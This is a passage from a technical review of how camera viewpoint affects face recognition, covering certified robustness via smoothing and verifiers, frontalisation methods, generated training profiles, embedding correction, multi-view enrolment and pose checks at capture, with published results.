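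This technique is called randomised smoothing. If the random viewpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner can't change for any move up to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose only the yaw varies, $\sigma$ is 5 degrees, and the vote is 90% to 10%. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the answer is safe for any turn of up to 6.4 degrees.

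*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for noise added to the pixels. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it applies to networks of any size. Li and colleagues extended the idea to changes such as rotation within the image plane. They certified correct answers for 30.4% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, over rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. This would add little for faces, since alignment already removes this rotation.

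*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to the same six camera parameters as in VIAT, for a camera moving in three dimensions. According to Durand and colleagues, another group uses smoothing to certify robustness to camera motion, but its method needs a point cloud, a 3D map of the scene.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the network on its own may still fail. The guarantee also depends on the renderings being accurate, and it has a small chance of being false because the software estimates the vote shares from a sample. A certificate is also slow to compute. A test in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) needed 2,000 runs of the network for each image.

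### A proof for flat scenes

Durand and colleagues prove their result for the original network without random sampling. Their method works for flat scenes, where a homography gives the exact position of every pixel after the camera moves.

Consider one pixel of the re-rendered picture while the camera slowly turns on the spot. At each angle, that pixel shows a different point of the original picture, and the software computes its value by blending the nearest original pixels. If the pixel's line of sight starts at an angle $\alpha$ to the side of the camera's axis, then after a turn of $\psi$ it shows the point at horizontal position

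$$u_0(\psi) = x_c + F\tan(\alpha+\psi)$$

where $x_c$ is the middle of the picture and $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees slides the middle pixel's source by 8.7 pixels. As the source slides, the pixel's value traces a curve. In one example, a pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey within 10 degrees.

The curve is too irregular for the next stage of the proof, so the software encloses it between straight lines, two above and two below. It first fits the lines to a sample of angles, which means the curve may still stick out between the samples. To rule this out, the software works out how steep the curve can get. If $J$ is the amount by which the curve sticks out beyond a line, and $J$ never changes faster than $L$ per degree, then between two sampled angles $a$ and $b$

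$$J(\psi) \le \frac{J(a)+J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}$$

For example, if $J$ is 0.01 at 2 degrees and 0.03 at 3 degrees, and $L$ is 0.1, then $J$ can't exceed 0.07 anywhere in between. If that bound is too loose, the software splits the interval and recomputes the bound for each part. It then moves the line outwards by the largest possible $J$, plus a small tolerance, so that the line holds at every angle in the range, including untested ones.

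A program called a verifier then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The summing keeps straight-line limits straight, but the replacement puts a kink in them. When the limits don't determine whether a sum is negative, the verifier may have to examine both cases, and the number of combinations can double with every such unit. If no combination gives a wrong category the highest score, the verifier has certified the image.

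Durand and colleagues ran this on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles) and a collection of traffic signs. These are the percentages they certified:

| Camera movement | Digits | Tiny photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
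| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |

For the digits, the share certified fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to zero for a yaw of up to 10 degrees. The researchers also tried a network for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. It had not been trained to be robust, and they certified it on 16% of the test images for shifts of up to 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

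An image may lack a certificate for reasons other than a failing viewpoint. Across all the movements tested, 178 runs on the traffic signs and two on the tiny photographs ran out of time. None did on the digits, but there too the straight-line limits allow combinations of pixel values that no single angle produces, and a wrong category may score highest only on one of those impossible pictures. The network may also have misclassified the original image.

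In this test, yaw means that the camera turns on the spot, so the picture mostly slides across the frame, and black borders appear beyond the original's edge. The yaw results therefore don't apply to a slanted photograph of a face. When the borders were filled with a mirror image of the picture, the share of tiny photographs certified for yaw up to 2.5 degrees rose from 34% to 42%. A face matcher's alignment step would undo most of the sliding.

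### The proof a face matcher would need

A classifier has to keep the same category, while a matcher has to keep a score above the threshold. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the photograph $x$ re-rendered from the angle $\theta$, and let $f$ again be the whole route from image to embedding. The verdict on two copies of the photograph can't flip within the angle $\Theta$ if

$$f(x)\cdot f(T_\theta(x)) \ge t \qquad\text{for every } \theta \text{ from } -\Theta \text{ to } \Theta$$

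For two different photographs of one person, $f(y)$ replaces $f(x)$. For two strangers, the score must stay below $t$ at every angle. Each proof would cover only one pair of photographs, so a proof for one person's passport picture would not apply to anyone else's.

The inequality itself is easy to handle because $f(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other embedding. If both photographs vary, the proof has to follow two runs of the same network. The standard file format for verifiers couldn't express that until a new version came out in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

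Size is a bigger problem. An aligned face crop contains 37,632 numbers, 48 times as many as an MNIST digit, and each needs its own limits. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, one image classifier had 138 million parameters, but the others had at most 3.8 million, and none of the tests used a face matcher.

Testing a matcher at every whole degree of yaw can rule out failures across the whole range only if there is also a proof that the embedding can't move far between tested angles. Suppose the cosine similarity threshold is 0.36, which allows 68.9 degrees between embeddings, and every tested angle moves the embedding by at most 40 degrees. No angle is more than half a degree from a tested one, so the proof only has to show that the embedding moves by less than 57.8 degrees per degree of yaw. A simple limit for a deep network multiplies the worst case of every layer, and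 the result is usually far too large to be useful.

Alignment makes the proof even harder, because a small change of angle can make a detected landmark jump or cause the detector to miss the face. For a flat photograph, you could calculate where the landmarks should appear and assume the detector finds them there. The alignment would then be a known function of the angle, but the certificate would no longer cover detection errors.

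Durand and colleagues assume that nothing in the scene hides anything else and that parallax is negligible. These assumptions fail for a solid head. When the head turns, the edge of the nose sweeps across the cheek, and a pixel there can switch from one to the other almost instantly, so the limit on the steepness of that pixel's curve is useless at that angle. And if the software guessed the depth of the face from one photograph, the proof holds only for the guessed head.

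### Certificates for face recognition so far

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, applied smoothing to ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet. Their generator of artificial faces had controls for pose, age, gender, smile and glasses, and they varied all five at once. For each of 500 artificial people, they sampled about 10,000 variants and checked how far the controls could move before the smoothed system might identify the person as somebody else.

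Pérez and colleagues call the share of faces certified over the whole range "remarkably low". They chose that range by eye, as the changes that still seemed to show the same person. They conclude that the three networks are extremely vulnerable, but a missing certificate doesn't prove vulnerability, for a face or an MNIST digit. The pose control also isn't measured in degrees, and the task was to pick one person out of many rather than to compare the similarity of two faces with a threshold.

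*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) comes closer to the pairwise property, because it limits how far a smoothed embedding can move. But it covers only small changes to the pixels and leaves changes such as rotation for later work. A certificate for pairs of faces under a real change of camera position is hard to find.

A rough calculation suggests that smoothing could provide such a proof in principle. Suppose the software renders a face at random yaw angles around the given one, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and averages the embeddings. If the centre moves by 5 degrees, the old and new distributions of angles still overlap by about 80%, so the average can't move by more than $2\,(2\Phi(0.25)-1) \approx 0.39$. If the original average has a length of 0.9, the two averages are at most 26 degrees apart and score at least 0.90, well above most thresholds.

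However, both averages must use renderings of the same model of the head. In real use, the second photograph comes from another camera, so the software would have to build a new model from what that camera recorded. The two models would differ, most of all in the skin that only one camera captured, and the calculation gives no upper bound on that difference.

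## Turning the face to the front before matching

Frontalisation turns a side view of a face into a front view before the network computes an embedding, because matchers do best with frontal faces. The correction is exact for a flat photograph, but a head is solid, so the software has to estimate part of the face. In recent tests, the estimated front view has often been harder to match than the original side view.

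### What the software has to guess

Scanning apps flatten a picture of an identity card using its four corners, but software can also do this from the card's tilt alone, without knowing how far away the card was. It computes the picture the camera would have taken if it had turned on the spot until it pointed at right angles to the card. Every point on the card then has the same depth, so the picture differs from a straight-on photograph only in size, position and roll, which alignment removes. The facial features end up in the right places, but stretching the picture doesn't restore lost detail. A face at a slant of 60 degrees covers only half as many columns of pixels as it would straight on.

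When software turns a face to the front, a wrong estimate of depth puts features in the wrong place. If the software assumes that a nose sticks out 35 mm when it sticks out 30 mm, the corrected nose tip is off by $5\tan\theta$ mm for a head turned by an angle $\theta$, which is 2.9 mm at 30 degrees and 8.7 mm at 60 degrees. The software must also either leave out the hidden side of the face or fill it in with a guess.

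The software computes the front view from the side view and from what it has learned about other people's faces, so even the best correction can't add information about the person. It can only make the existing information easier for the matcher to use. That would help a matcher built for frontal faces much more than one that has already learned to handle side views, and the results over the years fit this pattern.

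### Flat tiles, a standard head and a fitted head

Methods from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because researchers tested them with older matchers. They differ mainly in what they assume about depth.

*GridFace* (Zhou, Cao and Sun, 2018) uses no model of head shape. Its network divides the picture into a grid of 8 × 8 cells and predicts a separate homography for each, treating the face as 64 small flat tiles. A penalty keeps the corners of neighbouring tiles from drifting apart, and a second network, trained on 100,000 frontal faces, pushes the result towards a normal front view. GridFace only moves pixels that are in the photograph and doesn't fill in the hidden cheek.

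On photographs from social networks, at an FMR of one in 10,000, the FNMR was 36.6% without correction. A single homography for the whole face lowered it to 33.9%, and 64 homographies lowered it to 27.3%. This is to be expected from the geometry, since a single homography treats the face as a flat sheet, which can't follow the shape of a nose. But the gain depended on training the correction and the matcher together. When Zhou and colleagues trained the correction first and the matcher afterwards, the FNMR rose to 58.4%, far worse than without correction.

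*Effective Face Frontalization in Unconstrained Images* (Hassner, Harel and colleagues, 2014) uses the same 3D head model for every face. The software matches landmarks in the photograph to points on this model to work out where the camera was. For each pixel of the new front view, it then finds the corresponding point on the model, works out where that point appears in the photograph, and copies the colour. When many pixels in the new view copy the same pixel in the photograph, that part of the face must have been turned away from the camera. The software blends such areas with their mirror image from the other side of the face, except for the eyes, because mirrored eyes can look crossed.

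A standard head doesn't match the shape of each person's nose, but Hassner and colleagues argued that estimating a shape from each photograph does more harm, because two photographs of one person could then produce two different heads. Their front views raised the accuracy of a pre-deep-learning matcher on a public collection from 82.6% to 85.6%.

Later tests with neural networks were less favourable. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on faces they had corrected with this method. At an FMR of one in 100, the FNMR fell from 7.1% to 6.0%, but at one in 10,000 it rose from 36.6% to 41.8%. A test at only a lenient threshold would therefore have missed the increase in errors. The researchers attribute this increase to ghostly traces in the corrected pictures and changes to the shape of the face.

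Banerjee, Brogan and colleagues (2016), in *To Frontalize or Not To Frontalize*, tested Hassner's method and one of their own, each with three programs for locating facial landmarks. All six combinations often failed to produce a front view beyond 40 degrees of yaw. Filling hidden areas by mirroring the visible side of the face looked better but made recognition slightly worse in five of the six. Frontalising only the test images made recognition worse if the network had been trained on ordinary aligned photographs. Any benefit came from treating the training and test images alike.

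The third approach estimates a separate head shape for each photograph. Blanz, Grother and colleagues, in *Face Recognition based on Frontal Views generated from Non-Frontal Images*, described every head as a mixture of 200 laser scans:

$$S = \bar{s} + \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad C = \bar{c} + \sum_i \beta_i c_i$$

Here $S$ lists the positions of all points on the head and $C$ lists their colours. The averages over the scans are $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{c}$, and $s_i$ and $c_i$ are the main ways in which the scanned heads differ. The software adjusts the weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, along with the head's position and the lighting, until a rendering of the head matches the photograph as closely as possible. It then turns the head to the front. The software copies the skin visible in the photograph, including moles and scars, and uses the mixture of scans to predict the skin that is hidden.

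The researchers tested this in 2002 with photographs of 87 people and ten commercial matchers, and nine of the ten improved. In a further test with one leading matcher, the FNMR for faces turned 45 degrees to the left fell from 84% to 30% at an FMR of 1%. No later method in this section produced such a large gain at a fixed FMR, probably because the matchers of the time were built for frontal faces and had a lot of room to improve on turned ones.

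Blanz and colleagues also ran the frontal photographs through the same process, which changed the hair and background but hardly changed the viewpoint. When they compared each result with the original photograph, the best matcher recognised 98% of the people and the worst only 45%. So the correction itself can make a matcher fail to recognise someone, even when the face hardly needs turning.

### Painting the front view

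Newer methods skip the 3D head. A neural network trained on pairs of side and front photographs produces a front view directly, filling in the hidden cheek based on the visible one and its training. In a common design, a second network is trained to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones. This rewards the first network for convincing pictures, whether or not they are correct, so designers often add a penalty for changing the person's embedding.

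Mesec and Jović (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, tested a generator of this kind called FFWM. In published results on Multi-PIE, a studio collection of 337 people photographed from fixed angles, an older recognition network correctly identified only 5.5% of people from a full profile, but 93.2% after FFWM had produced a front view. A newer network trained with ArcFace reached 70.0% without any correction.

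On CFP-FP, the public benchmark of frontal and profile photographs, the result was the opposite. Running both photographs of each pair through FFWM cut the newer network's accuracy from 97.9% to 85.2%, producing seven times as many errors. Mesec and Jović suspect that FFWM had adapted too closely to Multi-PIE, whose training set shows only 200 people. Their own method instead generates side views as training data.

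### The 2025 test of head-pose correction

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) reports the most direct recent test, which is modelled on a police lineup and uses 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people. For each source photograph, a matcher picks the five photographs of other people that it scores as most similar. The researchers add one random photograph of the right person, and the matcher succeeds if it gives that one the highest score of the six.

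They tested two matchers, ArcFace and FaceNet, and two ways of turning a face. NextFace fits a 3D head to the photograph, much as Blanz and colleagues did, but with a more detailed model of the lighting. CFR-GAN generates a front view and removes objects covering the face. Both left visible flaws, so they also tried cleaning up the results with CodeFormer, a program that restores damaged faces using a learned catalogue of facial details. They processed all six photographs in each lineup but not the source photograph. The table shows the share of lineups in which the matcher chose the wrong person.

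| Treatment of the lineup | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| CFR-GAN | 19.6% | 41.3% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 22.2% | 31.3% |
| NextFace | 56.6% | 75.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 43.4% | 53.6% |

Every treatment made both matchers worse. With NextFace alone, FaceNet was wrong in three out of four lineups, while random guessing would be wrong in five out of six. Norman and Farid saw that CFR-GAN blurred the skin, while NextFace sometimes warped the face and left out the neck and shoulders. The study's design may have added to the harm, because the software processed faces that were already frontal and each comparison paired an untouched photograph with a processed one, the kind of mismatch that had caused problems in 2016.

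The correction did help some lineups. CFR-GAN with CodeFormer fixed 31.9% of the 30,535 that ArcFace had got wrong, and 42.1% of those FaceNet had got wrong. Many of these had been near misses. When a matcher chose the wrong person, the right one scored only 0.05 lower on average.

That also means chance may explain part of the improvement. Any change to six photographs with similar scores will shuffle their order, and a random order would put the right person first one time in six. Norman and Farid didn't try a meaningless change, such as a slight blur, for comparison.

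The harm outweighs the help because most lineups were right to begin with. Out of 1,000 ArcFace lineups, about 895 were right and 105 wrong. The table implies that CFR-GAN with CodeFormer repaired about 33 of the wrong ones and broke about 150 of the right ones. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of right lineups that broke at 60%, which doesn't fit its own totals.)

The test can't show whether correction helps with steep views in particular, because Norman and Farid don't report results by angle, and their photographs also vary in sharpness, lighting and how much of the face is covered. The lineup also has no threshold, so its error rate is not an FNMR.

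### An invented cheek can belong to somebody else

The main objection to frontalisation is that an invented part of a face can look right without matching the real person. A similar problem arose when people online used the chatbot Grok to "unmask" a photograph of a masked federal agent, then accused an uninvolved newspaper publisher because of the invented face. Cooper and Farid (2026) examined the problem after this incident.

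The researchers removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked image generators to complete them. The results looked like ordinary photographs. Their average ArcFace similarity to the true face was 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok (which completed only 80 of the faces). The average was 0.71 for two real photographs of the same person and 0.04 for photographs of two strangers. The completed faces kept some of the person's identity, but the test was easy because the upper half of each face came from the same photograph used for comparison.

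A second test used photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks and compared the unmasked results with their official portraits. At an FMR of 1%, 8.1% of the results failed to match. At an FMR of one in a million, 52.3% failed, compared with about 0.005% of pairs of real photographs of uncovered faces.

The result also varies by chance. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times from one photograph, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. The threshold for an FMR of one in a million, estimated from the spread of scores between strangers, is also about 0.42, so roughly half of the versions would match.

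A frontalised profile may well do better than these figures, because a profile shows one half of the mouth and jaw, while a mask covers both. But the output image doesn't show which parts of the face are invented.

### Correcting only some faces, or combining scores

Defenders of frontalisation can reply that the software could correct only the faces the matcher is likely to get wrong, or combine the corrected face with other evidence instead of replacing the original.

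Norman and Farid tried the first idea by training a program to predict from the source photograph whether ArcFace would fail, using measurements such as sharpness, lighting and the angle of the head. In a test on 48,965 photographs, it flagged 3,470. Of those, 92% were failures, but the program missed nearly half of all failures. Correcting the flagged lineups fixed 221 and broke 31, a net gain of 190, or about 0.4% of the test.

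The gain of 0.4 percentage points is a better estimate of what selective correction achieved in practice than the paper's headline figure. The paper reports that selective correction raised ArcFace's accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%, and it credits the prediction program. Reaching 92.8% means repairing 31.9% of all failures without changing any correct lineup, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. The paper acknowledges that its FaceNet figure, a rise from 73.0% to 84.4%, rests on such knowledge. In practice, correction repaired only 7% of the correctly flagged failures, perhaps because the easiest failures to predict are also the hardest to fix.

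The evidence for combining scores comes from an older study, *Exploring 3D Face Reconstruction and Fusion Methods for Face Verification* (La Cava, Concas and colleagues, 2024), which used surveillance pictures taken from slightly above. The researchers built 3D heads from the frontal mugshot on file and left the surveillance pictures unchanged. The mugshot shows both cheeks, so the software had to estimate less of the face. Three programs, including NextFace, each built a head, which the researchers rendered from 49 angles, up to 30 degrees in each direction. They trained a separate network on each program's renderings. For the final comparison, they used only the frontal rendering and averaged the three networks' scores.

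With the better of two network designs, the AUC (the chance that a mated pair outscores a non-mated one) was 77.3% without 3D heads, 82.1% with the best single program and 86.9% with the average of all three. At an FMR of 1%, each program alone raised the FNMR above the original 87.4%, while the average lowered it to 80.4%. For cameras and distances not in the training data, the FNMR fell only from 98.2% to 90.7%.

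The average was better on every measure, but it still missed four out of five mated pairs, which makes it of little use, and each test involved only 25 people. Averaging several networks tends to improve results regardless of what they have learned. La Cava and colleagues didn't average three networks trained without 3D heads, so it isn't clear how much the heads contributed. NextFace was the weakest of the three programs here and the weaker of two in the 2025 study.

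Neither study tried the most cautious form of the idea, which is to combine the score of an original side view with the score of its corrected version. Blanz and colleagues came closer in that they took the highest score from four corrected views of a person, and the FNMR fell to 10%, from 19% for the best single view. Taking the highest score also gives a stranger several chances to match, so the threshold has to rise to keep the FMR the same, as it did in their test.

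Written guidance already limits how criminal investigators may use generated faces. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that generated detail can push the right person out of the search results or give a stranger a high score. In one example, a search with an original surveillance picture returned the right mugshot with a low score, and a search with the sharpened version didn't return it at all. The guidance allows such tools but requires investigators to compare any candidate with the original picture before calling it a possible match. An automatic gate doesn't make this second comparison, so a wrongly generated cheek would directly affect its decision.

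## Training data, enrolment photos and capture checks

Developers can train the network on more side views, operators can store several views of each person, and camera software can prompt for another photograph when the face is turned too far. These are alternatives to repairing a side view before matching.

### Making side views for training

Steep views are scarce in training sets, so an obvious remedy is to generate more from existing photographs. Masi and colleagues did this in 2016 by rendering faces in different poses, 3D shapes and expressions. According to Cao and colleagues, Masi's team also rendered new views of the test photographs. Their system had an FNMR of 27.5% at an FMR of one in 1,000 on IJB-A, a public collection that covers all yaw angles. That figure reflects all the team's changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

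Mesec and Jović used a newer version of the idea, called defrontalisation. A generator turns a frontal face into a full profile, and the matcher trains on these profiles. The generator learned from frontal and profile photographs of about 50,000 people. It takes only the left or right half of a frontal face as input, so one photograph can yield two profiles.

The generator still has to estimate how far the nose sticks out, as frontalisation does. But an error probably does less harm in training, where it adds one slightly wrong picture to a set of millions, than at a border gate, where it can decide the result. Defrontalisation also adds no processing time after training. Mesec and Jović measured 5 milliseconds to compute an embedding, and 11 if the software frontalises the face first.

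To find frontal photographs, they measured how far the five landmarks were from the template after alignment. A turned head leaves a larger error, so a small error suggests a frontal face. They converted about 20% of the 5.8 million training images, or roughly 1.2 million. This increased the number of faces turned by more than 60 degrees about a hundredfold, from an original 11,000 or so.

The gain on the usual benchmarks was much smaller. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies and the number of pairs in each test.

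| Test pairs | Accuracy without generated profiles | Accuracy with them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FP, one frontal and one profile | 97.900% | 98.114% | 147 → 132 of 7,000 |
| CPLFW, different poses | 92.660% | 92.967% | 440 → 422 of 6,000 |
| CFP-FF, both frontal | 99.800% | 99.829% | 14 → 12 of 7,000 |
| LFW, everyday photographs | 99.800% | 99.783% | 12 → 13 of 6,000 |

The small loss on LFW amounts to a single pair. Mesec and Jović trained only one network each way, so a difference of one or two pairs is not meaningful, and chance may also explain part of the larger differences.

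Their results on Multi-PIE, the studio collection with fixed camera angles, are more convincing. The share of people identified from a full profile (90 degrees) rose from 70.0% to 78.6%. At 75 degrees, it rose from 95.6% to 97.0%, even though all the generated pictures showed full profiles.

Training on a hundred times as many profiles removed only about a tenth of the errors on CFP-FP. This fits the earlier finding that the rarity of some views in training data is only part of the problem, although generated profiles may also lack details that real ones have. The method doesn't address pitch, and the benchmarks would hardly reveal a weakness there. In CFP-FP, the two faces in a pair differ by an average of 69 degrees in yaw but only 12 degrees in pitch.

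### Correcting the embedding of a side view

DREAM, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2018, leaves the photograph alone and adjusts its embedding. If $e$ is the embedding before scaling, the corrected version is

$$e' = e + g\,r(e)$$

Here $r$ is a small network that computes a correction, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to apply. Cao and colleagues trained $r$ on frontal and profile photographs of the same people, so that the corrected profile embedding would be as close as possible to the frontal one. The value of $g$ depends on the yaw, which software estimates from 21 landmarks.

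$g$ is meant to be close to 0 for a frontal face and close to 1 for a profile. The formula printed in the paper gives values only from 0.27 to 0.73, so the version used in practice is presumably steeper. Varying $g$ matters because frontal faces don't need correcting. When Cao and colleagues applied the full correction to every face, the equal error rate in one test was 9.31%, compared with 8.45% when the correction grew with yaw.

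On the frontal and profile pairs of CFP, DREAM lowered the equal error rate from 8.40% to 7.03% for one network and from 7.89% to 6.02% for a deeper one. Frontalising the photographs instead raised the rate above 14% for both networks. Developers can also attach DREAM to a finished network without retraining it. For the first network, this lowered the rate on frontal and profile pairs to 7.71% and hardly changed the rate on pairs of frontal faces, which rose from 2.66% to 2.69%.

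DREAM reduced both false matches between two profiles and false non-matches between a profile and a frontal face. Changing the threshold can't reduce both. But DREAM can't separate two people whose profiles have the same embedding. It also ignores pitch, because Cao and colleagues considered faces with a large pitch rare.

More training photographs helped more than DREAM's correction did. On IJB-A, at an FMR of one in 1,000, DREAM lowered the smaller network's FNMR from 34.4% to 28.8%. Training that network on a much larger set of photographs lowered the FNMR to 16.4% without DREAM and to 13.2% with it.

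### Telling the network where the landmarks are

A steep view can also cause trouble before the network sees the face, when a misplaced landmark spoils the alignment. Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, tried to make the network less dependent on a well-aligned crop. Their method, KP-RPE, is an addition to the vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the crop into a grid of patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. How strongly patch $i$ draws on patch $j$ depends on the score

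$$e_{ij} = \frac{Q_i K_j^\top + B_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$Q_i$ and $K_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers computed from the two patches, so their product depends on what the patches show. $B_{ij}$ depends on position. In the usual relative position encoding, it depends only on the offset between the patches, such as two to the right and one up. In KP-RPE, it also depends on where patch $i$ lies relative to the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, so it changes if the face moves or shrinks within the crop.

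Kim and colleagues trained several versions of a model on aligned faces and tested them on CFP-FP, once with aligned crops and once with the detector's raw boxes.

| Position information | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 96.11% | 72.81% |
| Offsets between patches | 97.01% | 77.91% |
| Landmark coordinates only | 96.51% | 68.09% |
| KP-RPE | 96.60% | 93.56% |

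Supplying the landmark coordinates on their own made the unaligned result worse. The improvement came from relating each patch to the landmarks.

KP-RPE therefore mainly compensates for bad cropping and does little about changes in viewpoint. With aligned crops, it was no better than the version that used only offsets. In a larger network trained on more photographs, it raised accuracy on aligned crops from 98.94% to 99.01%, or about five more correct pairs in 7,000.

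KP-RPE can still help indirectly with steep views, because landmarks are harder to place there. One bad landmark shifts every pixel during alignment, but Kim and colleagues point out that in KP-RPE the other landmarks may still be right. The software has to find a face first, so KP-RPE can't prevent a failure to acquire. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) uses KP-RPE in a system that combines the face with body shape and gait.

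Newer training sets have again made more difference than network design. Kim and colleagues list CFP-FP accuracies for one older type of network trained on four different sets. These correspond to about 106 errors with the oldest set and 68, 58 and 53 with the others. With so few errors left, the benchmark is barely able to distinguish between good matchers.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2026) trains one network to identify people and locate facial landmarks at the same time. Its training data come from CPLFW, which other researchers use as a test, so comparing its CPLFW results with those of models that were not trained on these photographs would be unfair.

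### Storing more than one view

A system's operator usually can't retrain the matcher but may be able to choose which photos are on file. If the only photo on file is frontal and a new one can have any yaw up to 90 degrees, the two can differ by up to 90 degrees. With an added view from 60 degrees on each side, the new photo is never more than 30 degrees from the nearest one on file.

The system can compare the new photograph $x$ with each stored photograph $y_k$ and keep the highest score,

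$$s = \max_k\; f(x)\cdot f(y_k)$$

or it can average the stored embeddings into one, scale that to length 1, and compare only once.

For example, suppose the embeddings of a person's left and right views each lie 40 degrees from the frontal embedding, and the two shifts are at right angles to each other. A new left view then scores 0.77 against the frontal photograph, 0.87 against the average of all three, and close to 1 against the stored left view. A new frontal photograph scores 0.94 against the average, compared with nearly 1 against the stored frontal photograph.

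Comparing a new photo with each stored view separately preserves the side views best, but with three stored views the false match rate can be up to three times as high at the same threshold. Averaging the stored views avoids this increase and also evens out differences in expression and lighting.

### A test with a thermal camera

Evidence on how much extra views help comes from a rather special case, comparing thermal pictures with ordinary photographs on file, as a system might do at night. In *VTF900*, Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues (2026) photographed 900 people with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, which mostly records heat given off by the skin. People faced the cameras and also turned their heads up to about 60 degrees to either side.

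In one set-up, the file held ten frontal photographs of each person, and the highest score counted. In the other, it held all of each person's photographs, about 115 on average and from many angles, with their embeddings averaged into one. The table gives the share of mated comparisons that matched at an FMR of 1%.

| Network | New picture frontal: frontal file | New picture frontal: mixed file | New picture turned: frontal file | New picture turned: mixed file |
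|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIT-ResNet50 | 47.0% | 50.5% | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| ViT-B | 49.8% | 51.1% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 49.0% | 47.7% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| DPIT-VGG16 | 26.4% | 29.8% | 18.9% | 18.6% |

Most networks did better on turned faces with the mixed file. Abaare and colleagues conclude that enrolling several views narrows the gap between frontal and turned faces, but warn that the two set-ups aren't directly comparable. The set-ups differ in the number of people covered (888 and 900), the number of stored photographs and how the system combines them.

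With the extra views, DPIT-ResNet50, the best network on turned faces, improved by 4.2 percentage points on those faces. But it also improved by 3.4 points on frontal faces, which shouldn't need side views on file. Much of the gain could therefore come from having more photographs, or from averaging them, rather than from the side angles. DINOv2-B provides stronger evidence for storing side views, because it improved on turned faces while getting slightly worse on frontal ones.

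Abaare and colleagues also tested averaging on the mixed file alone. DPIT-ResNet50 matched 36.1% of the turned faces against the averages, and 30.5% when every pair of single images was treated as its own comparison. They caution that these rates aren't strictly comparable either, because the number of comparisons differs so much.

Keeping a few averages per person, each for a group of similar photographs, had mixed results. In a search among all 900 people, DINOv2-B ranked the right person first for 10.4% of turned faces with one average per person and 13.0% with four. For DPIT-ResNet50, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.2%. The best way to combine stored views therefore seems to depend on the network.

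These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary cameras. Thermal pictures lack much of the fine skin texture visible in ordinary photographs, and the networks missed about half the frontal pairs or more even at this lenient FMR. A good matcher for ordinary photographs misses far fewer, so it has less room to improve. The geometric argument for storing several views still applies, but a comparable test with ordinary cameras would have to keep the number of stored photographs per person the same and vary only the angles.

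Such a test should also spread the photographs over several visits. In VTF900, 715 of the 900 people came only once, so their stored and new photographs show the same hairstyle and were taken on the same day. An employer could photograph staff from several sides, but a border gate that relies on the passport portrait has only one view.

### Asking for another photograph

When only one photograph will be on file, it makes sense to get the viewpoint right at capture. Software can estimate yaw, pitch and roll from the picture, reject it if an angle is too large, and indicate which way the person should turn. Gentric (2021), in a talk for the biometrics company IDEMIA, gave limits of 5 degrees either way for yaw and pitch and 8 degrees for roll, the same as Grother recommends for everyday use.

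The international standard for such checks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), specifies how software should measure the quality of a face image, including how to estimate head pose. It covers photographs for identity documents or enrolment, and new photographs that need an immediate response. *Face Image Quality Assessment* describes OFIQ, free reference software for the standard. OFIQ's measurements can guide the person being photographed or the attendant.

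The standard covers the quality of one image at a time and excludes comparisons between images. Two photographs are harder to match the more their viewpoints differ, but checking each one separately is enough if both have to be close to frontal. Two faces that are each within 5 degrees of frontal can't differ by more than 10 degrees of yaw.

The check is only as accurate as the estimated angles. Yang and colleagues reported the average error of about 40 algorithms, including several versions from some companies, in the August 2025 edition of their NIST test.

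| Angle | How the test varied it | Lowest average error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | Camera moved sideways | 5.0° | 11.4° |
| Yaw | Head turned towards a target | 9.6° | 12.5° |
| Yaw | Camera moved sideways, angle read from a matching 3D head | 2.4° | 4.4° |
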